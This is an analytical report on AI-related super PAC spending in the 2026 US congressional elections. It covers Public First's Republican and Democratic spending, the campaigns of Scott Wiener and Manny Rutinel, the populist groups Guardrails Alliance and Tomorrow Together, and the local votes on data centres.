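Defending Our Values, the Public First network's super PAC for Republicans, spent $7.88 million on the 2026 congressional elections. It supported eight candidates and opposed two of their rivals, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, which compiles FEC reports up to 1 December. Chris Stewart, the former Utah congressman who co-founded Public First, leads the super PAC. The nonprofit Public First Action had supplied $7.94 million of the $8.41 million raised by the end of September.

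Jobs and Democracy, the sister group for Democrats, spent more than $13 million on Alex Bores's race. That left about $7.7 million of the money it had raised by the end of September, so without that race it would have been about the same size as its Republican counterpart.

### Why the network backs both parties

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither party has held 60 seats since 2010. President Trump can also veto bills until January 2029. A federal AI safety law therefore needs Republican votes, and probably a Republican president's signature, even when Democrats control Congress.

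Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so 41 senators can block a bill that would preempt state AI laws. Democrats could do this without Republicans if they stayed united. That would not have worked against the 2025 moratorium, which was part of a budget bill that could not be filibustered. The 60-vote rule gives a group that wants new federal rules a good reason to court Republicans, but it is a weaker reason for a group that mainly wants to keep state laws.

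Public First also wants to prevent AI safety from becoming one party's cause. Gage says the network believes that "both parties have to own the issue". Few voters have a settled opinion on audits of AI models, and many would take their view from their party's leaders. If voters came to see audits as a Democratic idea, a Republican who supported audits could lose a primary over it. This happened with climate policy. Republican senators sponsored major climate bills in the 2000s, and few would do so now.

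The AI industry was already spending heavily on Republicans. The Texas Tribune found that Leading the Future's American Mission accounted for more than three-quarters of the AI super PAC money in Texas congressional races through mid-March. If safety donors had stayed out of Republican primaries, they would have left the industry's spending there unopposed. Brad Carson's promise in June, reported by Axios, that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards" would have meant little to a Republican.

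### The candidates and their records

The sums in the table are the super PAC's spending in support of each candidate, from Transformer. The November results come from Gage.

| Candidate | Race | Amount | Message of the group or candidate | November result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Texas 35th | $1.49 million | Support for Trump | Lost |
| Celeste Maloy | Utah 3rd | $998,739 | Trump's praise; "reasonable guidelines" for AI | Not in Gage's list |
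| Rhett Marques | Alabama 2nd | $959,908 | Keeping the House Republican; limiting Silicon Valley's influence | Lost |
| Alexandra Mealer | Texas 9th | $904,612 | Staying ahead of China; uniform national rules | Lost |
| Scott Singer | Florida 25th | $857,426 | Same as for Marques | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | $262,625 | Keeping AI chips from China | Won |

Ricketts had the clearest record on AI of the six. He had sponsored a bill with a Democrat to stop sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and export controls are one of Public First's main policies. The nonprofit also advertised for Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the vote to remove the moratorium and was running for governor of Tennessee. Her race is missing from the table because the FEC does not cover elections for governor.

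De La Cruz's positions matched the safety movement's better than the advertisements for him suggested. His website called for stronger export controls on chips and better security at AI laboratories, along with support for AI and cryptocurrency development. The super PAC spent almost $480,000 on him before the March primary and about $1 million afterwards, during his runoff. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that the network's advertisements supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. In Texas, one promoted De La Cruz to Republicans and another promoted Colin Allred to Democrats, and neither mentioned AI. Yet in February Public First Action had said it wanted to make AI policy a standard campaign topic, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

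Mealer is the super PAC's hardest choice to explain. It spent almost $1 million on her, plus $98,042 against her rival, Briscoe Cain, even though she told the Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and would help pass Trump's framework for overriding state AI laws. Carson has said that preemption would be natural under a "comprehensive federal approach", according to the article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, but Trump's framework is far from comprehensive.

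In Utah, the group spent nearly $880,000 in one week of June to help Representative Celeste Maloy against Phil Lyman, a former state lawmaker. Stewart told the Deseret News (2026) that he wanted "reasonable guidelines for AI development". Maloy had worked for Stewart in Congress before succeeding him, so AI may not have been his only reason for choosing her. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes an AI super PAC's advertisement for Maloy, which relied on Trump's claim that she "will never let you down".

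A person familiar with the super PAC's plans stressed control of the House in the cases of Marques and Singer. Fox News' *Two House races take center stage* (2026) reported in July that the group saw both contests as chances to preserve the Republican majority. It also wrongly called them the group's "first campaign investments", because the Texas spending had begun by early March. The two races were probably the first choices for a $15 million Republican effort that the super PAC's network had announced the week before.

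Gage concludes that the network's Republicans "mostly lost", which is true of the five she lists. Her list omits Maloy and two other Republicans the super PAC supported, Kevin Hern ($808,341) and John Cowan ($758,576). Democrats also gained more than 40 House seats that year, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. These defeats are therefore poor evidence that Republican voters rejected AI safety.

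### Republicans with support from both networks

Hern was running for an Oklahoma Senate seat with Trump's endorsement. He was already the frontrunner when Leading the Future announced its support, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Defending Our Values could hardly expect to decide the race, but it may have wanted to ensure that a future senator would not be indebted only to the AI industry.

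The same thing happened on a larger scale in Florida, where Representative Byron Donalds was running for governor. By mid-August each network had spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026). Donalds had given both sides reason to hope. He had endorsed a light federal standard in private conversations and questionnaires, but had said that states should protect children from AI, as the outgoing governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted.

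Leading the Future's advertisements for Donalds promoted Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI. Public First Action's advertisements praised him for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI. They were closer to the network's purpose than the De La Cruz advertisement because they told voters what the sponsor wanted and would make it slightly awkward for Donalds to abandon the position later. Bela Sullivan of Issue One, a government ethics group, explained the spending in less flattering terms, saying the two sides "agree money gets you in the room".

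Donalds was also one of four Republicans in the $15 million effort's first advertisements, which cost more than $7 million. The others were Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Hawley was not up for election in 2026, but an advertisement praising him could show other Republicans that opposing the AI industry brings friendly publicity.

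### Florida's 25th district

The two networks took opposite sides in Florida's 25th district, mostly before the general election. The new district runs along the coast from Delray Beach to Miami Beach. Its voters favoured Trump by nine points in 2024 and Joe Biden by five in 2020. Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman from a neighbouring seat, ran there after Republicans redrew the map.

Three Republicans competed to face him. By July, Singer, the former mayor of Boca Raton, had raised nearly $2 million and the businessman Dan Franzese $1.5 million, according to Jewish Insider's *Moskowitz challenger runs on military record in contested GOP primary* (2026). George Moraitis, a former state legislator, had raised $840,000.

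Defending Our Values spent $857,426 supporting Singer and $740,265 opposing Franzese. The total, $1.6 million, was more than it spent on any other race. The two amounts are close partly because some of the mail seems to have compared the candidates. A July filing by Defending Our Values PAC (2026) lists two charges of $4,390.20 for mailers, one for Singer and one against Franzese. Singer won the primary in August.

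Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent more than $300,000 to support Moskowitz, the Democrat, in the primaries. The network that wants strict regulation, meanwhile, was helping a Republican who campaigned on cutting red tape.

Leading the Future and Public First hardly competed with each other in November. Transformer had recorded about 93 percent of Defending Our Values' total spending in the district by early August, before the primary. Miller and colleagues also report that both networks largely withdrew from most general elections. A simple scorecard that counted Moskowitz's victory as a win for Leading the Future over Public First would therefore exaggerate how directly they competed.

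It also exaggerates their importance. Each party spent nearly $25 million on the race, according to WLRN's *Democrat Rep. Jared Moskowitz wins newly created 25th district* (2026). Moskowitz won comfortably and credited his focus on the cost of living, along with voters' anger at Trump and the redrawn map.

### Doug Fiefia's state senate race

Fiefia's race in Utah is better evidence of whether a Republican can defy the party over AI. After his transparency bill failed in the state Senate under White House pressure, he ran for a seat there and spent months attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money.

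Axios reported that Fiefia "won election" on 23 June, which was primary day, so he had won the Republican nomination. The primary was the relevant test of party pressure, because only a primary lets Republicans replace one of their own with someone more loyal. Fiefia did not soften his position afterwards, telling Axios that "the chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't".

Fiefia's attacks on AI money could also have applied to Public First. It and the industry's network had put more than $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries that month, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*. Fiefia's example shows that a Republican can support AI rules without distinguishing the safety network's money from the industry's.

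One state senate primary can't show that AI rules are popular with Republicans, and voters may have chosen Fiefia for other reasons. On the same day, Representative Blake Moore beat Karianne Lisonbee, who had attacked him over a huge data centre that he did not directly oppose. Utah Republicans nominated both a critic of the AI industry and a congressman who stressed data centres' value to national security, so perhaps neither position lost a candidate many votes.

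### Conservative groups outside the two networks

The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative advocacy group that wants rules for AI, although Gage calls it "pro-AI" and lists it as an ally of Leading the Future. Its March launch announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), called for "real and strong guardrails" and legal liability for companies. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused the companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" while removing state protections. Its policy council has members from nine organisations, including the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation.

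Gage's label may come from the group's description of itself as "pro-innovation", the term accelerationists prefer. The Alliance uses the term to mean that AI can be useful if companies develop it responsibly. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) describes the group more accurately.

The group's election spending makes it look more like an ordinary Republican organisation. It spent $810,000 for Senator Susan Collins in Maine, about $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan and $171,000 for Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all of whom lost. This spending doesn't show that the group sides with the industry, but knowing who its donors are might. It announced a budget of at least $10 million, and the donors do not appear to be public. Until they are, the policies it asks for are the best evidence of its position.

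Its concerns also differ from those of the AI safety movement. Its launch video showed parents whose children had been harmed by chatbots, and its campaign grew out of earlier fights over children's safety online. Humans First, which organised the May letter to Trump about powerful models, has concerns closer to the movement's. Several large companies had already agreed to give the government early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The letter asked Trump to make such reviews compulsory.

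Other conservative groups want the opposite. *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* (Macias, 2026) reports that the Innovation Council supports candidates who favour deregulation and opposes those who want stricter rules. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs it. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found deleted pages on the council's website that dismissed worries about job losses and AI safety as "hoaxes". The council's donors are unknown. Building America's Future, a nonprofit, bought advertisements supporting a single federal standard, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*.

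Some on the right consider the conservative critics of AI a front for the left. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) makes this accusation on the conservative site Townhall. It may be true of particular groups, but it is unlikely to explain the whole movement. The Heritage Foundation did not need left-wing donors to become interested in family policy, and 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium before the Alliance existed.

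### Whether the money helped opponents of regulation

Democrats who want AI regulation could object that electing a Republican also helps Republican leaders keep control of Congress. Those leaders had shown little interest in federal AI rules and had tried to cancel state ones. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told the Texas Tribune that the effect of AI money on policy would depend on which party held the majority and which committees the new members joined. A first-term Republican who favoured safety tests could not bring a bill to a vote if the Speaker refused.

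Public First can reply that most of this money went into primaries, where it affected which Republican appeared on the ballot, and that the party would have nominated someone anyway. That argument is strong for safe seats but weak for Florida's 25th and Alabama's 2nd, where the super PAC's stated aim was to help Republicans keep the House.

The outcome described in the objection mostly did not happen. De La Cruz, Mealer, Marques and Singer all lost, and Ricketts, the only winner on Gage's list, had worked on restricting chip exports. But the network backed the four candidates who lost, so it can't take credit for their defeat, and four more Republican seats could have decided control of the House in a closer year.

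The super PAC could have remained bipartisan while concentrating on Republicans who had already taken a political risk over AI, as the nonprofit did when it advertised for Hawley. Instead it spent six times as much on the race in Florida's 25th District as on Ricketts. Some newcomers may have become useful allies, but Mealer had told voters before her runoff that she wanted to help pass the president's plan to override state laws.

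## Two authors of state AI laws run for Congress: Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel

Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel had both written AI laws as Democratic state legislators, so Public First already knew their views on AI. Both won US House seats in November 2026 with help from Public First's network. Wiener won California's 11th district, in San Francisco, and Rutinel took Colorado's 8th, north of Denver, from a Republican. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to keep Alex Bores out of Congress after he wrote a similar law, but it did not oppose Wiener or Rutinel.

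A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit called Wiener and Rutinel "architects of two of the country's most sweeping state-level AI laws". The two laws have little in common, and Colorado had repealed Rutinel's before he won his primary.

### What SB 53 requires

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

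According to Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (2025), the law requires developers to disclose how they manage safety risks, creates a process for reporting catastrophic incidents to the state, and gives legal protection to employees who raise concerns. It also set up CalCompute, a publicly funded computing cloud for academic and nonprofit researchers.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must report a serious incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Utah's failed HB 286 used the same size thresholds and the same 15-day deadline.

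Unlike SB 1047, the law does not block the release of a dangerous model. Each company also writes its own framework, so it can limit what it has to comply with by promising little.

### The Colorado AI Act

The Colorado AI Act addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It covered software that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or education. Developers and the businesses using their software would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent unlawful discrimination. The businesses would also have had to assess their systems regularly, tell people when software was helping to make decisions about them, and offer a way to appeal. The law could have applied to a bank using a simple program to score loan applicants, but not to a laboratory testing the world's most powerful model internally. The industry's complaint about a patchwork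 of state laws is therefore stronger against this law than against SB 53.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in a special session in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. Transformer reports that Colorado then repealed and replaced the act after a backlash from industry and the Trump administration. The original version apparently never took effect.

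Rutinel was one of the act's sponsors in the state House, which he had joined only in late 2023 to fill a vacancy, and Robert Rodriguez led the bill in the state Senate, so "architect" overstates Rutinel's role. His other AI bill was closer to the safety movement's concerns. It would have protected whistleblowers at companies developing the most advanced AI, much as SB 53 does, but it failed in 2025. According to Transformer, he also has ties to effective altruism and a long record of work on animal welfare, which is another effective altruist cause.

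### Wiener against Pelosi's choice

Wiener entered the race in October 2025, shortly before Nancy Pelosi announced that she would give up the seat she had held since 1987. California puts all candidates on one primary ballot, and the top two go on to November regardless of party. In the 2 June primary, Wiener won nearly 41 percent of the vote, Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors with strong union support, nearly 30 percent, and the technology millionaire Saikat Chakrabarti 18 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *How the battle for Pelosi's seat* (2026) credits Pelosi's endorsement in May with lifting Chan into second place.

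Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, but AI does not seem to explain her choice. *Democrats' internal fights sway the race to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (Dovere, 2026) reports that her relationship with Wiener had become strained after he planned to run before she announced her retirement and would not step aside for her daughter.

By 30 June, Wiener had raised more than $4.5 million and Chan nearly $1.1 million, according to JNS's *Commanding fundraising lead for Scott Wiener in race to succeed Pelosi*. Public First had also supported Wiener earlier in the year, through a PAC funded by the investor Garry Tan and other technology figures. Transformer notes that this support became public well before the election, unlike the network's help for Rutinel.

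Three weeks before the general election, Public First Action gave another $3 million to support Wiener (Zhou, 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). The nonprofit transferred the money to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch article. Under the terms Anthropic had announced, its own gifts could not fund this transfer.

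Zhou suggested that the $3 million might exceed everything Chan's campaign had raised, which looks right. On 29 October, The Phoenix Project's *The Astroturf Network's Choice* reported that Wiener had raised $5.7 million, more than twice as much as Chan, so she had raised less than $2.9 million.

The FEC's 2024 decision on canvassing may also have made outside money unusually useful to Wiener. Gazetteer SF reports that his campaign and Families for an Affordable SF, a super PAC supporting him, paid some of the same people and planned canvassing together. The super PAC had spent more than $260,000 on him by the end of March.

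Chan conceded on 4 November. Wiener led 55 percent to 44 at the time, with about 57 percent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) quotes Chan as expecting the margin to "narrow significantly".

AI came up more in this campaign than in most, though housing and Israel's war in Gaza still received a great deal of attention. *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) describes how both candidates wanted to restrain AI but differed on how to do it, and how even their canvassers were learning to answer voters' questions about it.

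Wiener's campaign launched an AI chatbot parodying Chan and advertised it on billboards, then withdrew it after five days when Pelosi and other Democratic women condemned it, according to Head Topics' *Scott Wiener Wins San Francisco Congressional Seat From Nancy Pelosi*. The stunt was awkward for Wiener because he wrote SB 53, although the law doesn't cover parodies like this one.

### Rutinel's primary and the Republican seat

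Rutinel won the Democratic primary on 30 June with just under 60 percent of the vote. Shannon Bird, a more moderate former state representative, won 36 percent, according to Colorado Politics' *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Colorado's 8th CD Democratic primary* (2026).

Most of the outside spending in the primary helped Rutinel. The table combines figures from Transformer and The Colorado Sun's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026).

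| Group | Purpose | Amount | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino Victory Fund | For Rutinel | $1 million | Received $2 million from Public First Action |
| Latino Victory Fund | Against Bird | $1 million | Same |
| You Can Push Back | For Rutinel | About $980,000 | Funded by Chris Larsen |
| Women Vote | Against Rutinel | About $1.3 million | None known; tied to Emily's List, which elects women |
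| Pro-Choice Majority Action | For Bird | About $90,000 | None known |

The Colorado Sun counts a total of $3 million from Latino groups. If that includes the $2 million from Latino Victory Fund, donors concerned with AI paid for about three-quarters of the roughly $4 million in outside help for Rutinel. His campaign raised another $4 million, nearly double Bird's total. More than $250,000 of Rutinel's campaign money came from people who work at AI companies, most of them at Anthropic.

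Public First may have paid another group for reasons besides secrecy. House Majority PAC had discouraged the top AI groups from spending in the race, according to a New York Times report that Transformer cites. Latino Victory Fund was also a more natural messenger in a district that is about 40 percent Latino.

In November Rutinel beat the incumbent, Gabe Evans, by about 56 percent to 41. KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026) reports that this was the widest margin since the district was created, in a race that attracted more than $32 million from super PACs. Democrats and Republicans had each won the seat once before, both times by less than a point.

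Rutinel probably did not make his record on AI laws central to his campaign, although Miller and colleagues write that he did. He said in a debate that Coloradans needed a representative who understood AI and would "stand up to these artificial intelligence companies". But the Colorado Sun reported that he and Bird agreed on nearly every issue, and that he argued the district should have a Latino representative. Latino Victory Fund's online advertisements concentrated on immigration, drug prices and voting rights.

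Republicans did not focus on his AI record either. They attacked his past as a vegan activist in a district where the meat company JBS is one of the largest employers, according to The New Republic's *The Ex-Vegan Looking to Unseat a Republican Cattle Rancher in Congress*. Denver7's *Democrat Manny Rutinel unseats Rep. Gabe Evans in Colorado's 8th Congressional District* reports that Evans campaigned mainly on border security, public safety and the cost of living.

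### Why Leading the Future left them alone

Leading the Future seems to have attacked only Bores, although Wiener was the obvious target if it wanted to punish a legislator for an AI bill. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the bill to which Fortune traces AI companies' serious interest in elections. By September the network's Democratic arm had entered 15 Democratic primaries. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* names 14 candidates it supported and one it opposed, Bores. Citation Needed had recorded $8 million of spending against candidates by July, which matches what the network spent on Bores.

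Leading the Future has not publicly explained this. One possible reason is that Wiener and Rutinel were both favourites, which made them riskier targets than Bores, an underdog. Rutinel had led the betting on Kalshi since December, although the polls were mixed.

The alternatives were not obviously better for the industry. Chan also wanted to restrain AI and stood to the left of Wiener, who had substantial support from technology donors and was known as a business-friendly Democrat. In Colorado, attacking Rutinel could have weakened him in one of the seats that might decide control of the House. That would have angered Democratic leaders, whom Leading the Future wanted as friends, and House Majority PAC had already asked AI groups to stay away.

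The trouble over the Bores campaign may also have mattered, but it can't be the full explanation, because the network chose Bores in November 2025, when it could have chosen Wiener and had not yet faced any backlash.

### A changed result or an expert legislator

Wiener and Rutinel could both raise millions themselves, and both had supported AI regulation before the Public First network existed. Public First's support for them therefore isn't a clear example of any of the effects Campaign Legal Center attributes to super PAC money, which it argues can decide who can run a viable campaign, who wins a close race, and how the winner later votes.

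There is little evidence that the money changed either result. On the early count, Bird would have needed about one voter in eight to switch from Rutinel to her. In November, Rutinel benefited from a very good year for Democrats. Seth Masket, a political scientist at the University of Denver, had predicted that the district would go back and forth with "whatever party is having a good year". Bird would probably have beaten Evans too.

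The case is a little better for Wiener. The Phoenix Project, an advocacy group hostile to his donors, cited polls that showed a close race in late October. A $3 million gift was then a reasonable precaution, though the result suggests he did not need it. On the partial count, Chan would have won if about one in 18 voters had switched to her. The Phoenix Project also argued that technology money was hurting Wiener, but any such harm was not enough to defeat him.

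A donor might instead be paying to send someone to Congress who already knows and cares about AI. The evidence for this is much stronger for Wiener. California has enacted more than 100 of his bills, and after Governor Newsom vetoed one AI bill, Wiener wrote another that Newsom signed. Newsom, who stayed neutral in the race, called him "a bit of a legend" for his ability to pass bills. Rutinel has a much shorter record, with one AI law that his state repealed and one AI bill that failed. But he has seen what happens when a law covers more businesses than its supporters can win over.

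But a donor can't take credit for electing an expert legislator who would have won anyway. If the money changed neither the result nor the legislator's views, the donor has bought some gratitude and access, and has perhaps shown other legislators that writing an AI bill attracts help. That could be worth $3 million if it leads to more bills, though nobody can yet count those bills.

Even if the money decided the races, it would have changed fewer votes in Congress on AI than one might expect, because Chan would probably have supported many of the same AI bills as Wiener, and Bird agreed with Rutinel on most subjects. But Public First could gain a member who was more likely to write an AI bill, notice a bad clause and spend time on the subject.

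### What two new members can do

Wiener and Rutinel take office in January 2027 with Democrats in the majority. Any member may introduce a bill, but most House bills never get a hearing, because committee chairs decide which ones to take up. Party leaders then decide which bills reach the floor. Wiener's skill at passing laws in Sacramento will help him less at first because he will have no seniority.

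A new member's influence on AI policy depends heavily on committee assignments. The Energy and Commerce Committee handles much of technology and consumer law, but it seldom has room for first-term members. The Science Committee, which covers AI research and testing standards, is a more realistic possibility. A junior member of either can question company executives at a hearing and propose amendments when the committee revises a bill. The chair normally decides whether to issue subpoenas, which some Democrats have promised to send to technology companies.

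Wiener and Rutinel may be most useful in the argument over preemption. The FRONTIER Act would restrict state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting, two of the main subjects of SB 53. Wiener knows what California requires and can tell colleagues which requirements a clause would cancel. Stopping or weakening a federal law is also much easier than passing one, as NDTV Profit points out.

After the election, Wiener promised to "rein in the threat of artificial intelligence" in a post that listed several other aims first, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi's San Francisco seat in US midterms*. Rutinel's victory statement, in Townhall's *Democrat Manny Rutinel Flips Colorado House Seat Blue* (2026), covered groceries, petrol and health care but not AI. In the remarks the press quoted, neither man named an AI bill he would introduce or a committee he hoped to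 join. Valerie Foushee, who already co-chaired the House Democrats' AI commission, was more specific that week, promising to regulate chatbots and seek federal transparency standards for generative AI.

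## Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together: campaigning against AI industry money

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, both new in 2026, are super PACs from the AI populist camp. Before the November elections they attacked ten congressional candidates for siding with the AI industry or benefiting from its money, and all ten lost. The two groups mostly attacked candidates and campaigned on AI and data centres, whereas Public First had spent most of its money helping candidates, often in advertisements that did not mention AI.

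### Founders, donors and money

Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, two Democratic operatives, launched Guardrails Alliance on 18 June, five days before the primary in New York's 12th district. The group had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections, according to *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026). Gage lists its donors as AI-industry employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors.

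Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the group as an organisation of rank-and-file AI workers that collects small donations, but seven OpenAI employees had together given more than $215,000 by July, an average of about $31,000 each.

Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, started Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy in September, using money from Democratic Party donors. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) puts the group's spending at $6.5 million, which matches the total for the two campaigns it announced in October. Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) reports a $4 million campaign against four House Republicans, and Gold's *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (2026)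 reports $2.5 million of advertisements against two Republican senators.

By comparison, Leading the Future had received about $125.8 million by 29 October, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*.

### How the method works

A candidate who benefits from an industry super PAC usually loses no support over it, because few voters find out who bought the advertisements. The populists want voters to know when AI money is behind a candidate. If enough voters find out and hold it against the candidate, the help loses more votes than it wins, and sensible candidates stop wanting it. A small group can attempt this against a large one because it can publicize the industry's spending without having to match it.

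The method also depends on frightening politicians, as Leading the Future's attack on Alex Bores did. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 7 October Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that Thomas directs, sent politicians a letter warning of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced its first general-election advertisements.

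Guardrails Action's own polling suggested that attacking AI industry money would work. Common Dreams reports that around 85 percent of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending on the midterms, compared with roughly 72 percent who were concerned about money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

The method is arguably unfair, because candidates cannot refuse an independent expenditure. Leading the Future may spend a million dollars on a candidate who never asked for it. The candidate can publicly reject the help, as Greg Casar urged all Democrats to do, but the advertisements will run anyway. A super PAC could also harm a candidate it disliked by praising them under an AI company's name, though nobody seems to have tried this.

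### The local fight over data centres

The public was already angry about AI before the populists began campaigning, because of data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. In the first three months of 2026, before either super PAC existed, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures that Brookings cites. American Journal News' *Data center donors pour millions into competitive U.S. Senate races* cites an ABC News poll in which 66 percent of Americans opposed building more data centres in the country and 72 percent opposed them in their own communities.

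In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and went against the industry in every one except in Harwood, North Dakota. About half the measures were in Ohio. Gage counts almost 20 there, while the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 21 that passed.

The Cato Institute also points out that the measures differed. Some banned data centres or paused their construction, while others required local approval or changed zoning rules, which a voter could support without wanting to stop construction. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already organising against a project, so the 41 places are not a fair sample of the country. Still, losing 40 of 41 is a very bad result for an industry that had promised these towns jobs and tax revenue.

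It is less clear how much the votes had to do with AI. Thomas told Holzman, in *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, that people in her group's research were most opposed to data centres built specifically for AI. She concluded that they objected both to the buildings and to who was making the decisions. That is plausible, but she has an interest in turning a zoning dispute into a national campaign. Nick Owens, an Ohio activist quoted in News 5 Cleveland's *Republicans try to reshape the data center narrative*, talked about pollution and the loss of farmland. Local grievances like these are enough to explain a vote against a very large building.

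Democratic candidates noticed the anger too. Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026) ("Defeat for the AI giants"), summarising a Politico investigation, reports that no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024. In the 2026 elections 659 did, and another 387 attacked large technology companies. These advertisements cost more than $103 million in total, so the two populist super PACs funded only a small part of the advertising for the message they were promoting.

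### Jimmy Gomez in California's 34th district

Representative Jimmy Gomez was the only Democrat among the ten targets. His Los Angeles district is safely Democratic, and under California's top-two system he faced another Democrat in November, the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres. Leading the Future had backed Gomez.

Guardrails Alliance divided $1.2 million among attacks on Gomez and two Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The money went to streaming television and digital ads, including on YouTube. Gonzales-Torres won.

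This race is more informative than the other nine because the national swing to the Democrats can't explain its result. After a super PAC attacked the Democratic incumbent over AI money, voters replaced him with another Democrat.

But Gomez was already vulnerable, because another challenger from his left, David Kim, had come within three points of beating him in 2022. Many Democrats were also impatient with their party's incumbents in 2026. In North Carolina, for example, Valerie Foushee survived by less than a point. Gomez's democratic socialist opponent would probably have attacked him over corporate support even without Guardrails Alliance, so it is hard to separate the effect of the super PAC's advertisements from that of the opponent's own campaign.

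Attacking Gomez also carried little political risk for a group allied with the Democrats, since the seat would stay Democratic whoever won. Attacking a Democrat in a close race against a Republican would have been a much better test of whether the group puts AI ahead of party.

### Jon Husted in Ohio

Both populist groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican whom Ohio's governor had appointed to the Senate seat JD Vance gave up to become vice president. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, the former senator whom the cryptocurrency industry had spent $40 million to defeat two years earlier.

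Brown himself made data centres an important issue in this race. By 20 July he had released two advertisements on the subject, according to *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026). Marketing Brew's *Ad spend on data center messaging surges ahead of midterms* reports that his campaign spent 38 percent of its advertising money in July and August on advertisements that discussed data centres. One played only the noise of a data centre, while text on the screen called Husted "their champion". Brown accused him of bringing more than 225 data centres to Ohio with excessive tax breaks. Husted replied that Brown used to support them too.

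In August, ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026) reported Republicans' fears about the issue. In a leaked memo, the party's Senate campaign committee called the race "a dead heat" and described data centres as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to News 5 Cleveland. The committee had a reason to exaggerate, because it had sent the memo to technology companies to ask for help with the industry's image. But Husted's own side was also admitting that Brown's attack was working.

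Tomorrow Together announced its Senate advertisements on 23 October, eleven days before the election and after early voting had begun. Its $2.5 million also had to pay for attacks on Senator Roger Marshall in Kansas. Guardrails Alliance did not name Husted among its first three targets on 7 October, so it probably entered the race later. The Republican committee alone was spending $46.5 million across eight states, most of it in Ohio and Iowa. Brown's data centre advertisements had already been running in Ohio for three months by the time the two groups joined the race.

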